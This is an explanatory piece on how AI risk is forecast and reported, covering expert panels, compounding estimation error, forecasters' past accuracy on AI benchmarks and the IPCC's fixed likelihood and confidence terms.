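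Risk modellers already use structured panels for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert gives, over two rounds, a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. One model of ransomware attacks has ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert makes 50 of these estimates, which takes weeks or months. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes. The panel's estimates are more considered, but they can't be used to measure what a profession thinks.

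Panels on cyberattacks can check their judgements against decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that panels on biological attacks have no comparable record and must reason about attacks that never happened. Errors also build up when analysts multiply estimates for each step of an attack. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of nearly five when the errors are independent, and by 32 when they all run in the same direction. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered calibration against real outcomes an unsolved problem, and said that too few people understand both AI development and the specific danger being assessed.

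### How forecasters have done so far

Some forecasts about AI can already be compared with outcomes, much as opinion polls can be compared with election results. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, exceeding the 2026 forecast and reaching the 2030 forecast years early.

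The benchmark's problems change, so later sets may be harder, although the institute will count the result as at least 33 per cent. A reader of the post pointed out that the section had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two problems. The 95 per cent interval for five out of 15 runs from 15 to 58 per cent, so the score is poor evidence of how much better the model had become, but it is good evidence that the experts misjudged the published number, which the question asked about.

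The institute's 2022 tournament provides a longer record, with 38 of its 172 questions now resolved. It brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four AI outcomes (three benchmark scores and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad), experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the medal alone, which AI systems won in July 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

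Four related outcomes from one period can't establish that experts always underestimate AI. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat extending the trend. So a survey median deserves more trust than one famous researcher's guess, and a publisher who has past data should print the trend beside the forecast.

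Short-range AI forecasts could already carry a pollster's warning about past error, such as: "In this organisation's 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 25 per cent to the four AI results that occurred." The warning would be of little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight, as Cooke's method would, might therefore barely change the estimate of extinction risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

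### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports uncertainty in fixed terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, and "very unlikely" at most 10. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, rates how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. A finding can therefore be likely but based on limited evidence. A probability from an expert survey, reported alone, doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is.

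Readers often misunderstand verbal probabilities. Members of the public asked to put a number on "very likely" gave a mean of 62 per cent, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same tendency towards the middle of the scale in 25 samples from 24 countries. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance and others a 50 per cent chance, so readers' attitudes can influence how they interpret the word.

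Adding the numbers helps somewhat. The international study also showed half the participants the words with the probability in brackets. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 40 per cent of this group understood the intended meaning, compared with 27 per cent of those who saw only the words, so most readers still got it wrong. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print words and numbers together, and to give a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", wherever the evidence allows.

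The likelihood words would work badly for the gravest AI risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's wording experiment, one group put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and another at 1 in 15 million. "Very unlikely" covers both, but readers would want to respond very differently to them. A fixed scale would be more useful for developers' claims. When Anthropic called a catastrophic risk "very low", readers couldn't tell what probability separated "very low" from "low".

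Expert surveys would do better to borrow the confidence scale. AI Impacts could have reported its 2024 result as "median answer 10 per cent, middle half of answers 1 to 25 per cent, low confidence because forecasts of this kind cannot be checked against past events".
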